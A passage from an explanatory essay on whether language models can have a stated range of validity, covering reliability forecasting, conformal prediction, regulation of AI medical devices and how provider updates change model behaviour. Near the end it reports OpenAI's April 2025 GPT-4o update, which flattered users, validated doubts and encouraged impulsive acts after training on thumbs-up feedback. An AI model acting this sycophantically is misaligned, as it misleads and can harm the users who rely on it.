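y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

before they rescale the total to lie between 0 and 1. The number α sets how much wrong answers matter. With α = 1, it represents a user who relies on the model when they are at least 50 percent confident, and with α = 99, one who requires 99 percent.

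| Confidence the user requires | Alpaca 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 % | 0.466 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90 % | 0.397 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95 % | 0.393 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99 % | 0.392 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 has the best score of the eight models in the first row and the worst in the last. The paper concludes that larger models can give cautious users false confidence. But the scores in the last row are very close together, and they come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, with BERT's predictions used in place of people's beliefs. At the threshold in that row, the scores depend almost entirely on questions the model gets wrong, so they imply that people gave every model slightly more than a 60 percent chance of answering those questions correctly. The evidence that people fail to foresee errors is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are worse at foreseeing them in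 larger models.

### Are easy questions safe?

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested whether users can rely on a model never to fail at simple tasks. They gave 32 models, up to GPT-4, additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and text editing tasks. They rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100 by the percentage of people expected to fail it. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, and "elmtweoascnednkg" (acknowledgements) scores 97.

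Accuracy fell as this rating rose, so people's sense of difficulty gives some information about where a model will fail. But almost no task had a difficulty level low enough that models made no errors. Even on the easiest questions, no LLaMA model reached 60 percent accuracy. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly at medium and hard questions, though it was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty.

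If a model declined hard questions, users could also see where it stops being reliable. The earliest models often gave nothing that counted as an answer. Later ones nearly always answered, but many of the additional answers were plausible and wrong. GPT-4 almost never avoided a question, and models generally were not much more likely to decline harder questions than easier ones. People whom Zhou and colleagues asked to check the answers often accepted wrong ones. They caught errors dependably only on easy additions and many of the anagrams, where checking is simple.

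The study left out models that use tools or reason at length, so its findings can't be assumed to apply to most current systems. Some later models do decline questions. Qwen3-8B, for example, declined every unanswerable question in the test by Meng and colleagues. The evidence on easy questions comes from a second project with the same lead author.

### Rating the question and the model on the same scales

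A single scale of difficulty cannot explain why a model solves a hard geometry problem and fails at a simple question about chemistry. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) uses 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it requires. GPT-4o follows written rules to rate each question's demands on every scale from 0 to 5 or more. A nineteenth measure is how hard the answer is to guess. On a sample of questions, GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people.

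They then ran 15 models on 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. For each scale, they plotted the share of right answers against the level of demand, leaving out questions that demanded more on any other scale. A model's *ability* is the level at which it gets half the questions right, so an ability of 4 doesn't mean the model has mastered level 4.

A small reasoning model from DeepSeek has ability levels of 4.5 in quantitative, 4.3 in logical and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, requires levels of 2, 1 and 0 in those three abilities, and the model answers 90.5 percent of the set correctly. The olympiad problems in OlymMATH Hard require levels around 4 and sometimes 5, and it answers 13.3 percent of them correctly. Both sets are supposed to test mathematical reasoning, but neither score alone would have predicted the other.

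Zhou and colleagues train a second program on a model's past results to predict whether the model will succeed on a single question. The program estimates the probability of success from the question's 19 ratings, without needing the model to attempt the question. The table shows how often such a program gives a higher probability to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, averaged over the 15 models. Predicting from a model's average accuracy alone would score 0.5. The two comparison methods predict from the text of the question, one with a Llama model trained for this and the other with numerical summaries of the words.

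| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Trained Llama model | Word summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks as the training questions | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the 19 ratings predict no better than the trained Llama model. They do better on new material, where a user most needs a forecast. The predicted success rates were off by about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. That is accurate enough for choosing between models, but a 4-point error is larger than the 2.5 percent failure rate that Zhao would allow the support chatbot.

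Forecasts for single questions are weaker, especially for reasoning models. The 2025 preprint of the same paper reports that the score falls from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks for GPT-4o, and from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1. Suppose a company used the forecasts for o1, which answers 84 percent of the questions correctly, to send the riskiest fifth of new questions to staff. If the forecasts for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, the company would catch about 42 percent of the failures. The failure rate would fall from about 16 percent across all questions to about 11 percent on those left to o1, so the forecasts would help but would not cleanly separate safe cases from unsafe ones.

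According to the preprint, the decline probably occurs because the 20 benchmarks leave many combinations of demands untested and contain few questions hard enough for the best models to fail. The shortage of hard questions has probably worsened since o1 came out in 2024. Forecasting a current model's failures would require harder questions and scales that extend to higher difficulty.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for a wider audience, claims that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88 percent accuracy. That figure seems to be GPT-4o's 0.88, which comes from familiar tasks and measures how well the forecasts rank questions, not the percentage of forecasts that are right.

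The results also show that GPT-4o still gets some easy questions wrong. The model, which is newer than those in the 2024 study, scored between 89.0 and 98.9 percent on five benchmarks made up entirely of low-demand questions. Some of its errors may come from faulty answer keys, but a user would still have been wrong to assume that it never fails at simple tasks.

*PredictaBoard* (2025) proposes ranking pairs of a model and a program that predicts its successes, using both familiar and new kinds of question. Developers could then compete to make failures more predictable as well as rarer. A company that can send doubtful cases to staff might reasonably prefer a model that is 85 percent accurate with predictable failures to one that is 90 percent accurate with unpredictable failures. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the demand scales to choose a small set of test questions that can replace a whole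 benchmark.

### Predicting from the length of the task

People who hand out work usually know roughly how long it should take, so a limit on task length would be easy to apply. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* presents such limits for AI agents, based on more than a hundred software tasks. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR times human experts on the tasks, runs each model about eight times on each one, and fits a curve to the results. The curve relates the probability of success to the logarithm of the human time t, and one can write it as

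p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The parameter k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80 percent horizon, h / 4^(1/k).

For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, METR puts the 50 percent horizon at 16 hours or more and the 80 percent horizon at about 3 hours. If the first figure is exactly 16 hours, k is about 0.83, and the same curve gives a task length for any other success rate:

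| Success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50 % | 16 hours |
| 80 % | 3 hours |
| 95 % | 27 minutes |
| 97.5 % | 12 minutes |
| 99 % | 4 minutes |

For a company that can accept only 2.5 percent failures, the headline horizon of 16 hours therefore shrinks to 12 minutes. METR does not make the extrapolation in the last three rows, which assumes that the curve keeps its shape at high success rates. The extrapolation also depends on the first row, which is uncertain. If the 50 percent horizon were really 32 hours and the 80 percent horizon were still 3 hours, the curve would be flatter and the 95 percent limit would drop to about 13 minutes. A longer headline horizon therefore does not by itself mean that a model is more dependable on short tasks.

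METR estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time, but warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. A good estimate requires plenty of tasks near that length, and when a model solves most of the longest ones, the results give only a lower limit. The estimate also depends on the rule for counting failures, as METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol show.

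The curve has a more basic limitation as a forecast, because it averages over all tasks of the same length. If the model always fails at one kind of three-hour task, people cannot predict that failure from the task's length. In addition, the horizon describes software tasks, and people do not always know how long an unfamiliar job would take an expert.

### Declining to answer, with a guarantee

A company can also use the model's scores to identify doubtful cases and pass them to staff. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for setting the score threshold for doubtful cases so that the error rate has a known limit. In its simplest version, *split* conformal prediction, the company sets the threshold using cases that the model was not trained on.

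Suppose the chatbot has to find the cause of a disputed charge, and gives a probability to each of three causes: a duplicate, an annual fee and a currency conversion. The company takes n past disputes whose true cause it knows, and calculates a score for each:

s = 1 − the probability that the model gave to the true cause

A high score means the model was far off. To limit errors to a share α, the company sorts the scores and sets its threshold q to the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new dispute, it keeps every cause whose score is at most q.

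The new dispute's true cause has a score too, although nobody knows it yet. If the new dispute is of the same kind as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking, ignoring ties. It is at most q exactly when it takes one of the first k places. Therefore

P(the true cause is kept) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

With 19 past disputes and a limit of 10 percent, k is 20 × 0.9, or 18. Suppose the 18th smallest score is 0.70. The company then keeps every cause with a probability of at least 0.30, and the chatbot answers only if one cause remains.

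| | Duplicate | Annual fee | Conversion | Causes kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First customer | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | duplicate | the chatbot answers |
| Second customer | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | duplicate, annual fee | staff take over |

The guarantee holds even for a bad model, which would produce a high threshold and send most disputes to staff. But the 10 percent applies to all disputes, not just those the chatbot answers. If the chatbot answers half of them, up to 20 percent of its answers could be wrong.

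The limit is also an average over the samples of past disputes that the company could have drawn. For a limit of 2.5 percent, the smallest possible sample is 39 disputes, with the highest of the 39 scores as the threshold. This threshold has a 0.975^39, or 37 percent, chance of excluding the true cause in more than 2.5 percent of future disputes. To bring that chance below 5 percent, the company needs 119 disputes, the same number as in the chatbot's acceptance test, because the calculation is the same.

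The proof makes one assumption about the cases, that the new score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Statisticians call this *exchangeability*. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) informally describes it as a sequence being equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from one fixed population satisfy it. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) notes that exchangeable cases need not be independent, but they must all have the same distribution. The assumption fails if a price rise brings in new kinds of dispute, or if the company gets its first customers who write in Yoruba. The new scores will then tend to fall near the top of the ranking, and the chatbot will miss the true cause more often than the company planned.

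Barber and colleagues, in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), worked out how much of the guarantee survives. Their version lets the company give each past case i its own weight, and the result is

P(the true cause is kept) ≥ 1 − α − Σ_i w_i × d_i

Here w_i is the weight of case i as a share of the total, with the new case counted as 1. The distance d_i is the largest change in the probability of any event when case i and the new case are swapped in the data, called the *total variation distance*. *Group Permutation Testing in Linear Model* (2026) also explains the loss of coverage by these swaps. If the cases are exchangeable, every d_i is zero and the original guarantee holds.

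Suppose the company has 50 disputes from before the price rise, each with a distance of 0.2, and 49 from after it, each with a distance of zero. With equal weights, each of these and the new dispute counts for one hundredth, so the loss is at most 50 × 0.01 × 0.2, or 10 percentage points. This reduces a 90 percent guarantee to 80 percent. If the company gives each older dispute a tenth of the weight, the total weight is 5 + 49 + 1 = 55, and the maximum loss falls to 5/55 × 0.2, or 1.8 points. The company would have to guess the distances, because they depend on disputes that have not happened yet. Ben-David and colleagues' bound has a similar problem with its distance between domains.

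### Which method comes closest to a stated range?

| Method | What someone can check beforehand | What they need to know about future use |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | likeness to questions the model has already answered | whether success on those questions carries over to the new ones |
| Demand scales | the ratings of the question | whether past tests covered similar combinations of demands |
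| Task length | the time an expert would need | whether the tasks resemble METR's software tasks |
| Conformal prediction | the model's scores for the possible answers | whether the cases come from the same population as the past ones, or how far they differ |

The demand scales come closest to the ranges in Roche's insert. Rating a question requires only its text, and a provider could publish limits, such as level 2 for quantitative reasoning, along with the model's success rate on questions below them. METR's horizon is a single number, so it would be even easier to publish, but it covers only one kind of work and its published success rates are far too low for most customers.

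Conformal prediction gives the firmest limit on errors, but the range of cases it covers is the vaguest. Its guarantee applies to "disputes like the past ones", and a customer can't check whether theirs is similar enough. Like an overall failure rate, the limit covers all customers together, so the model can still fail more often for one group, such as those who write in Yoruba.

A company could combine the two methods by using the demand ratings and the customer's language to divide messages into groups, then setting a separate conformal threshold for each group. Exchangeability would then have to hold only within each group, which is a weaker assumption than exchangeability across all messages. Each group would need its own 119 past disputes for the 2.5 percent limit, so the company could form only a few groups and would have to send staff any message that fits none of them.

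## Can a system that accepts any question have a range of validity?

The company with the support chatbot can pass unfamiliar messages to staff because it has decided what the chatbot is for. The developer of the underlying model has made no such decision. The same model will explain a late fee, translate a poem or suggest a dose of insulin. This generality suggests an argument that a language model cannot have a range of validity at all:

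1. To state a range of validity, someone has to set limits on known influence factors, as Roche does for temperature and haematocrit.
2. A language model accepts open-ended input.
3. Nobody has a complete list of the factors that affect its accuracy on such input, and the known factors do not act independently.
4. Therefore nobody can state a range of validity for a language model.

Most chatbots accept open-ended input, but this does not rule out a range of validity, because a maker does not have to vouch for everything a device accepts. A glucose strip will also react with the sugar in a drop of orange juice, but Roche's figures apply only to blood. A reading for orange juice is outside that range, and the figures for blood are still sound.

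The limits of a language model's range are harder to notice. People can easily tell orange juice from blood, but a customer can move from a disputed charge to a question about consumer law in one sentence and get equally fluent answers to both.

### Forty thousand combinations

The premise about influence factors is a more serious obstacle. Suppose a developer wants to show that serious failures are rarer than 2.5 percent under all conditions, and considers only four factors: 4 versions of the model, 20 languages, 50 domains and 10 prompt styles. If every combination has to pass the chatbot's acceptance test of 119 conversations without a serious failure, the developer needs

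4 × 20 × 50 × 10 = 40,000 combinations

40,000 × 119 = 4,760,000 conversations

Experts would need about 79,000 hours, or 40 working years, to grade the conversations at one minute each. Many results would also be wrong by chance. About 28,000 of the combinations would wrongly fail the test if the true failure rate were 1 percent everywhere, and about 2,000 would wrongly pass if it were 2.5 percent everywhere.

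The developer can avoid most of this work if the effects of the factors add up. For failure rates, a suitable scale is the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the failure rate p divided by the success rate:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + version effect + language effect + domain effect + style effect

The formula has one parameter for the baseline combination and one for the effect of each of the other 3 versions, 19 languages, 49 domains and 9 styles, for a total of 1 + 3 + 19 + 49 + 9 = 81.

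Adding effects on this scale means multiplying the odds. Suppose the chatbot fails in 2 percent of English conversations written in full sentences. If Yoruba triples the odds of failure and writing in fragments doubles them, the formula predicts six times the odds for fragments in Yoruba, or a failure rate of 10.9 percent. The developer can calculate this rate without testing the combination.

If the measured rate is 30 percent, the two factors *interact*, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. A formula that allows for an interaction between every pair of factors has 1,855 parameters. One that allows for every possible interaction has 40,000, as many as there are combinations to measure, so it saves the developer no measurements.

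A common rule of thumb in statistics is to have at least ten failures per parameter. At a failure rate of 2.5 percent, the developer would need about 32,000 conversations for 81 parameters and 742,000 for 1,855. Even then, the developer would have only estimates with margins of error, which are weaker than the 95 percent bound that 119 conversations provide for a single combination.

### Do the factors interact?

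Anthropic's figures for three models on Global MMLU, a set of translated exam questions, allow a rough check of whether model and language interact. If they did not, changing from English to another language would multiply the odds of a wrong answer by the same factor for every model.

| Model | English to Igbo | English to Kyrgyz |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | × 2.7 | × 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | × 2.2 | × 1.6 |
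| Gemini 3.1 Pro | × 2.0 | × 2.2 |

Gemini's multipliers differ enough from Claude's to give inaccurate predictions. Applying them to Claude's English score gives predicted error rates of 13 percent for Igbo and 15 percent for Kyrgyz, but Claude's actual error rates are 17 percent and 11 percent.

Model and subject interact more strongly. In Meng and colleagues' tests, Mistral-Small beat Qwen3.5-9B on trivia but lost on commonsense questions. Rescaling the scores cannot make these effects additive, because an additive formula ranks the models in the same order in every subject. Language and subject interact too. Hupkes and Bogoychev found that some languages looked much harder or easier for a model depending on whether the questions were local or translated from English.

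The evidence on prompt format is more encouraging. Sclar and colleagues, cited by Zhao, found that the choice of format can change comparisons between models, which is also an interaction, here between format and model. But Hua and colleagues showed that rigid scoring caused much of the reordering of models in their tests, and in Ku's tests the instructions made almost no difference to the strong reasoning models. If developers could ignore prompt style, the 40,000 combinations would shrink to 4,000. They can't yet, because spelling errors still lowered the accuracy of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

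These studies show that 81 parameters are too few. None of them varied all four factors together, so they don't establish whether 1,855 would be enough. No formula can include a factor that nobody has thought of. Millions of people were already using these systems by 2025, when Thinking Machines Lab identified server load as the main cause of varying answers at temperature zero.

### Benchmarks that claim to be general

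Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no benchmark can be broad enough to represent language ability in general, which would mean that a developer cannot use one to avoid listing factors. They compare the idea to a museum in a *Sesame Street* children's book that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum has one room for carrots and another for things found on a wall, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

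Raji and colleagues' main examples are ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and GLUE, a set of language tasks that its makers presented as a test of general language understanding. They object that builders of such benchmarks choose easily available tasks without a theory of the abilities they want to measure. In the 1980s, by contrast, researchers used shared tests for specific jobs such as speech recognition and machine translation, so they could ask whether a test resembled the job.

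Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful and object only to the claim that they are general. Benchmarks have grown much larger since 2021, but more questions don't support that claim unless someone can explain what the questions are a sample of. The demand scales are one attempt to describe questions systematically.

### Operational design domains

Engineers who build self-driving cars have a similar problem, because they cannot test a car on every road in all weather. They therefore state an *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions in which the car is designed to drive. If an ODD includes highways in clear weather but excludes city streets and snow, good results on the highway do not justify using the car in the city.

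Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes operational design domains (ODDs) for AI systems in general. Khlaaf considers the safety of general models "intractable" to evaluate without an ODD, because they have too many applications, and proposes assessing risk separately for each intended use. Aviation regulators similarly certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general.

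An assessor first chooses an application, such as health or law, then considers who uses the system or is affected by it, which of its parts could cause harm, which protected groups it might harm, and what the organisation could lose. Combining these categories helps reveal hazards that a general audit would miss. It does not show how often the hazards will occur, which Khlaaf leaves to later work.

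Zhao points out that even a self-driving car needs both a list of the conditions in its operational design domain (ODD) and their probabilities. Suppose a car has one serious failure per million kilometres on dry roads and ten in rain, and its ODD includes both. It will average 1.9 failures per million kilometres if it drives 10 percent of the distance in rain, and 5.5 if it drives half the distance in rain.

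A chatbot also needs some way to recognise questions outside its ODD. If 4 percent of the messages to the support chatbot are not about billing, and a filter catches 95 percent of those, the chatbot will still answer the rest, which are untested questions making up 0.2 percent of all messages. The company could probably accept that figure, but only if it has measured how well the filter works on real messages.

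### Sampling from one use

If a company specifies a use instead of a model, it no longer needs a complete list of influence factors. It can define the range as a population, such as the billing disputes that its customers bring this year, and test a random sample. The sample will contain the influence factors and their combinations roughly as often as they occur in practice, whether or not anyone has listed them. The company still needs only 119 conversations without a serious failure, even if its customers produce 40,000 combinations of conditions. Similarly, an opinion poll in a large country needs hardly any more respondents than one in a small country.

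So a range can be defined by a population, without limits on known factors, but such a range is less useful in some ways. A combination that occurs in one conversation in 1,000 has an 89 percent chance of being absent from a sample of 119. If the chatbot always fails on that combination, the overall failure rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points, but every customer whose conversation includes it gets a bad answer. As with conformal prediction, customers also cannot check whether their own question is covered, and the result may no longer hold if the mix of customers changes.

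Makers of general-purpose instruments specify each function separately. A multimeter's manual gives separate ranges and error limits for voltage, current and resistance, so the multimeter doesn't need a single overall accuracy figure. A language model developer could likewise publish one specification for billing questions in English and another for translation from Greek.

But a multimeter has only a few functions, and its user selects one with a dial, so they know which accuracy figures apply. One message to a language model may require arithmetic, law and Greek. A company can add something like a dial by having customers choose a task from a menu and testing the model on each task separately.

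### Intended use in law

Medical device law already ties approval to a use. In the United States, a maker has to state which patients a device is for and what it does for them. Under the common 510(k) procedure, the maker then shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A major change in the intended use requires a new notification, as the FDA (2025) reminds one maker in a clearance letter.

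The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates models and uses separately. Providers of *general-purpose AI models*, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, must document them and give information to companies that build on them. The Act's accuracy requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, which it identifies largely by their intended purpose, such as screening job applicants. Once those requirements take effect, providers must state a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions for use. A company that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties.

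The Act therefore does not require anyone to state error limits for everything a general-purpose model can do. Stettinger's *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems* proposes using ODDs to assess whether high-risk systems comply. Neither approach helps much with a general chatbot that people consult about their health, regardless of what its provider intended.

The FDA is considering another approach for medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), an August 2026 FDA discussion paper acknowledges that exhaustive testing of these devices may be impractical and that the bounds of their intended use may be uncertain. It suggests assessing them somewhat as regulators assess doctors. A device would first be tested on clinical knowledge, safety and communication, and its maker would then have to confirm its performance in real or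 realistic clinical conditions. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that this confirmation could range from tests on past patient data to a prospective study.

The comparison with doctors is a good reply to the argument from generality, since nobody lists every question a doctor may answer before licensing them. But examiners can assume that a doctor who passes difficult exams can also do simple arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues found that such assumptions often fail for language models, and Bean and colleagues found that a model's exam scores did not predict how well its users did. The clinical stage would therefore have to provide most of the evidence. The FDA has not adopted the proposal. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that it received hundreds of comments.

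### A product cleared for one task

The clearance letter mentioned above is for UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025. In June 2026, its maker, UpDoc (2026), announced that the app was the first cleared medical software in which patients interact with large language models.

The app has a narrow range. It is available only on prescription, and patients with type 1 diabetes should not use it. A clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rules for adjusting the dose. Patients can then report their glucose, meals, symptoms and medication by voice or chat, and the software calculates the next dose using fixed rules from the clinician's plan. According to the FDA summary, if a patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient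 to seek medical attention. Similarly, a glucose meter displays "HI" instead of a number when glucose is above its measurable range.

UpDoc shows how a company can keep a conversational system within a range that regulators accept, but it provides little evidence of how reliable the conversation is. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* never mentions a language model, lists clinical studies as "not applicable" and gives no error rate for the conversations. The evidence consists of software documentation and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely. If the app recorded "fifteen" as "fifty", the fixed rules could work correctly and still produce the wrong dose.

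Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) cautions that the public record describes an insulin product of limited scope, not a general AI doctor. UpDoc also advertises help with laboratory orders and coordination between care teams, neither of which is in the cleared indications.

Error rates are also missing for AI devices other than UpDoc. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, reports that only 34 of 1,357 authorised AI devices were linked to registered prospective trials, and only three had results for outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. Authorisation for a narrow use therefore specifies what a product is for, but users may still not know how often it fails.

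### Which version of the argument survives?

The argument from generality fails if it is meant to cover every use of a language model. A company can define a use, sample from it and state a failure rate, even if it cannot list all the influence factors. It can also restrict the model's role, as UpDoc does by having fixed rules set the dose.

A narrower claim still holds, which is that nobody can currently state limits on known factors within which a general-purpose model will meet a given failure rate for every user. The list of factors is incomplete, and the known ones interact too strongly for developers to test them one at a time. This claim is empirical, and it would weaken if newer models proved as insensitive to language and subject as the best ones seem to be to prompt format, because far fewer tests would then be enough.

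For now, this problem affects anyone who types a question into a general chatbot. The provider could sample all its users' conversations and publish an average failure rate, but that average would combine questions about recipes with questions about drug doses, so neither a cook nor a patient could use it to judge how likely they are to get a wrong answer.

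## What changes when a provider updates a model?

Even a failure rate for one narrow use describes only the system tested. Suppose the company with the support chatbot tests 119 billing conversations in May and finds no serious failure. In July, the chatbot starts giving wrong advice about late fees, although customers ask the same questions and the model has the same name. Four kinds of event could have caused this.

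| Event | What changes | Counterpart for a glucose meter |
|---|---|---|
| The provider points an alias at a new version | the weights | a different meter in the same case |
| The provider serves the same weights differently | hardware, kernels or the choice of server | a repair to the electronics, or a botched one |
| The provider changes what surrounds the model | system prompt, filters, default settings, or the router that decides which model answers | a new formula for the haematocrit correction |
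| The provider retires a version | the versions that users can choose | the maker stops selling the strips |

All four can look like drift to a customer, but in JCGM's vocabulary an instrument drifts when its readings change because its own properties have changed. A laboratory that replaces an old thermometer has not observed drift, even if the new one carries the old label. A model's weights are numbers in a file, so they don't decay as the enzyme on a test strip does. The model's behaviour changes because someone has replaced, repaired or adjusted part of the served system. A serving fault that the provider has introduced without noticing comes closest to drift in JCGM's sense.

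The cause of a change in reliability affects how often the company should test. If a thermometer gains 0.10 °C a year, the company can use a control chart to forecast its error. It can't forecast a chatbot's behaviour from five steady months, because the provider may replace the model tomorrow. The company therefore has to test after every change.

### The prime number test

The best-known study of such changes is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), which compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The first version of the paper covered four tasks: recognising prime numbers, responding to sensitive questions, writing code and solving visual puzzles. GPT-4's accuracy on prime numbers fell from 97.6 to 2.4 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4 to 86.8 percent. Both models improved by about two percentage points on the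 visual puzzles.

Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagreed in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. Let a be the share of primes that a model calls prime, b the share of composite numbers that it calls prime, and π the share of primes in the test. Then

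accuracy = π × a + (1 − π) × (1 − b)

When π = 1, the accuracy equals a. A program that always prints "prime" will score 100 percent, and one that always prints "composite" will score zero, although neither does any arithmetic.

Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers. Each was the product of two primes above 30, so a model could not use a shortcut such as checking the last digit. The March version called nearly all of them prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. The update had changed which answer the model usually guessed, and both versions would have scored about 50 percent on a test with equal numbers of primes and composites.

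They explain this by distinguishing a model's capabilities from its behaviour. A model acquires its capabilities in the first, expensive stage of training, which developers do not repeat. Developers then shape its behaviour by *fine-tuning*, a cheaper stage that they repeat regularly. Fine-tuning can bring out a capability or suppress it. In March, GPT-4's answers averaged 821 characters, though they often listed the possible divisors without dividing by any of them. In June, GPT-4 did not reason step by step as requested, and its answers averaged 3.8 characters.

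The revised edition of Chen and colleagues' paper has eight tasks, and its prime number test includes composite numbers. The table gives GPT-4's results on seven of the tasks.

| Task | What the figure counts | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite? | right answers | 84.0 % | 51.1 % |
| Counting "happy" numbers | right answers | 83.6 % | 35.2 % |
| Sensitive questions | direct answers | 21.0 % | 5.0 % |
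| Opinion survey | questions answered | 97.6 % | 22.1 % |
| Programming problems | code that passes as written | 52.0 % | 10.0 % |
| The same problems, with surrounding text removed | code that passes | 52.0 % | 70.0 % |
| Questions that require several Wikipedia searches | answers that match the key | 1.2 % | 37.8 % |
| American medical licensing exam | right answers | 86.6 % | 82.4 % |

With the revised set of numbers, the drop in accuracy on the prime-number test shrank from 95 points to 33, so the choice of numbers accounted for most of the original drop. The remaining drop is still larger than Narayanan and Kapoor's test would suggest. If the revised set contains even numbers and multiples of five, the March version may have recognised many of those as composite without being able to tell whether harder numbers were prime.

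Other rows also fit the explanation that behaviour changed. The June version wrote better code but put formatting marks around it, which made the code fail when a program ran it directly. In the Wikipedia task, the March version sometimes found the right answer but wrote it in a form that the surrounding software could not read. Another task involved happy numbers, which lead to 1 when the squares of their digits are added up repeatedly (19 gives 82, 68, 100 and then 1). Asking for reasoning raised the March version's accuracy on this task from 27.0 to 83.6 percent, but raised the June version's only from 32.0 to 35.2 percent. These figures do not show whether another prompt would have restored the lost accuracy.

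Some of the difference between any two tests would occur even if nobody had updated the model. Chen and colleagues measured this variation on the opinion survey by running each version of GPT-3.5 twice. Answers differed between the two runs on 2.8 percent of questions for the March version and 7.0 percent for the June version. Between the two versions, they differed on 27 percent, which is clearly more than repetition alone would produce. Chen and colleagues give no such baseline for the medical exam, where 12.2 percent of GPT-4's answers changed between versions.

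A change in a model's behaviour can do as much damage as a loss of ability. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that prompts that worked for users may stop working, and that software built on a model may break. In a news article quoted in Willison (2023), the developer Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 had declined but still asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changes in "undocumented and mysterious ways".

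### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 without an announcement because it expected the change to be subtle. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version's responses were *sycophantic*, meaning too focused on pleasing users. As well as flattering users, they validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

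OpenAI traces the fault to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. During this stage of training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter account, attributes the fault to too much focus on short-term feedback.

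Before release, the update scored well on OpenAI's fixed sets of questions, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results. OpenAI now calls that the wrong decision and has promised to announce even subtle updates.

The incident involved two of the four kinds of change. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday it began restoring the old version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Someone who used "GPT-4o" throughout that week could have encountered the old version, then the new version with its first system prompt, then the new version with an edited prompt, and then the old version again.

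### Faults in serving the same weights

A model can also get worse when nobody has changed its weights. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers overlapped.

- From 5 August, the service sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. A change in how it spread the load then made this more common.
- On 25 August, a change meant to speed up the servers began to give high probabilities to tokens that did not belong. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives the example of a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer.
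- Also from 25 August, a new method of selecting tokens exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. As InfoQ (2025) reports, this affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

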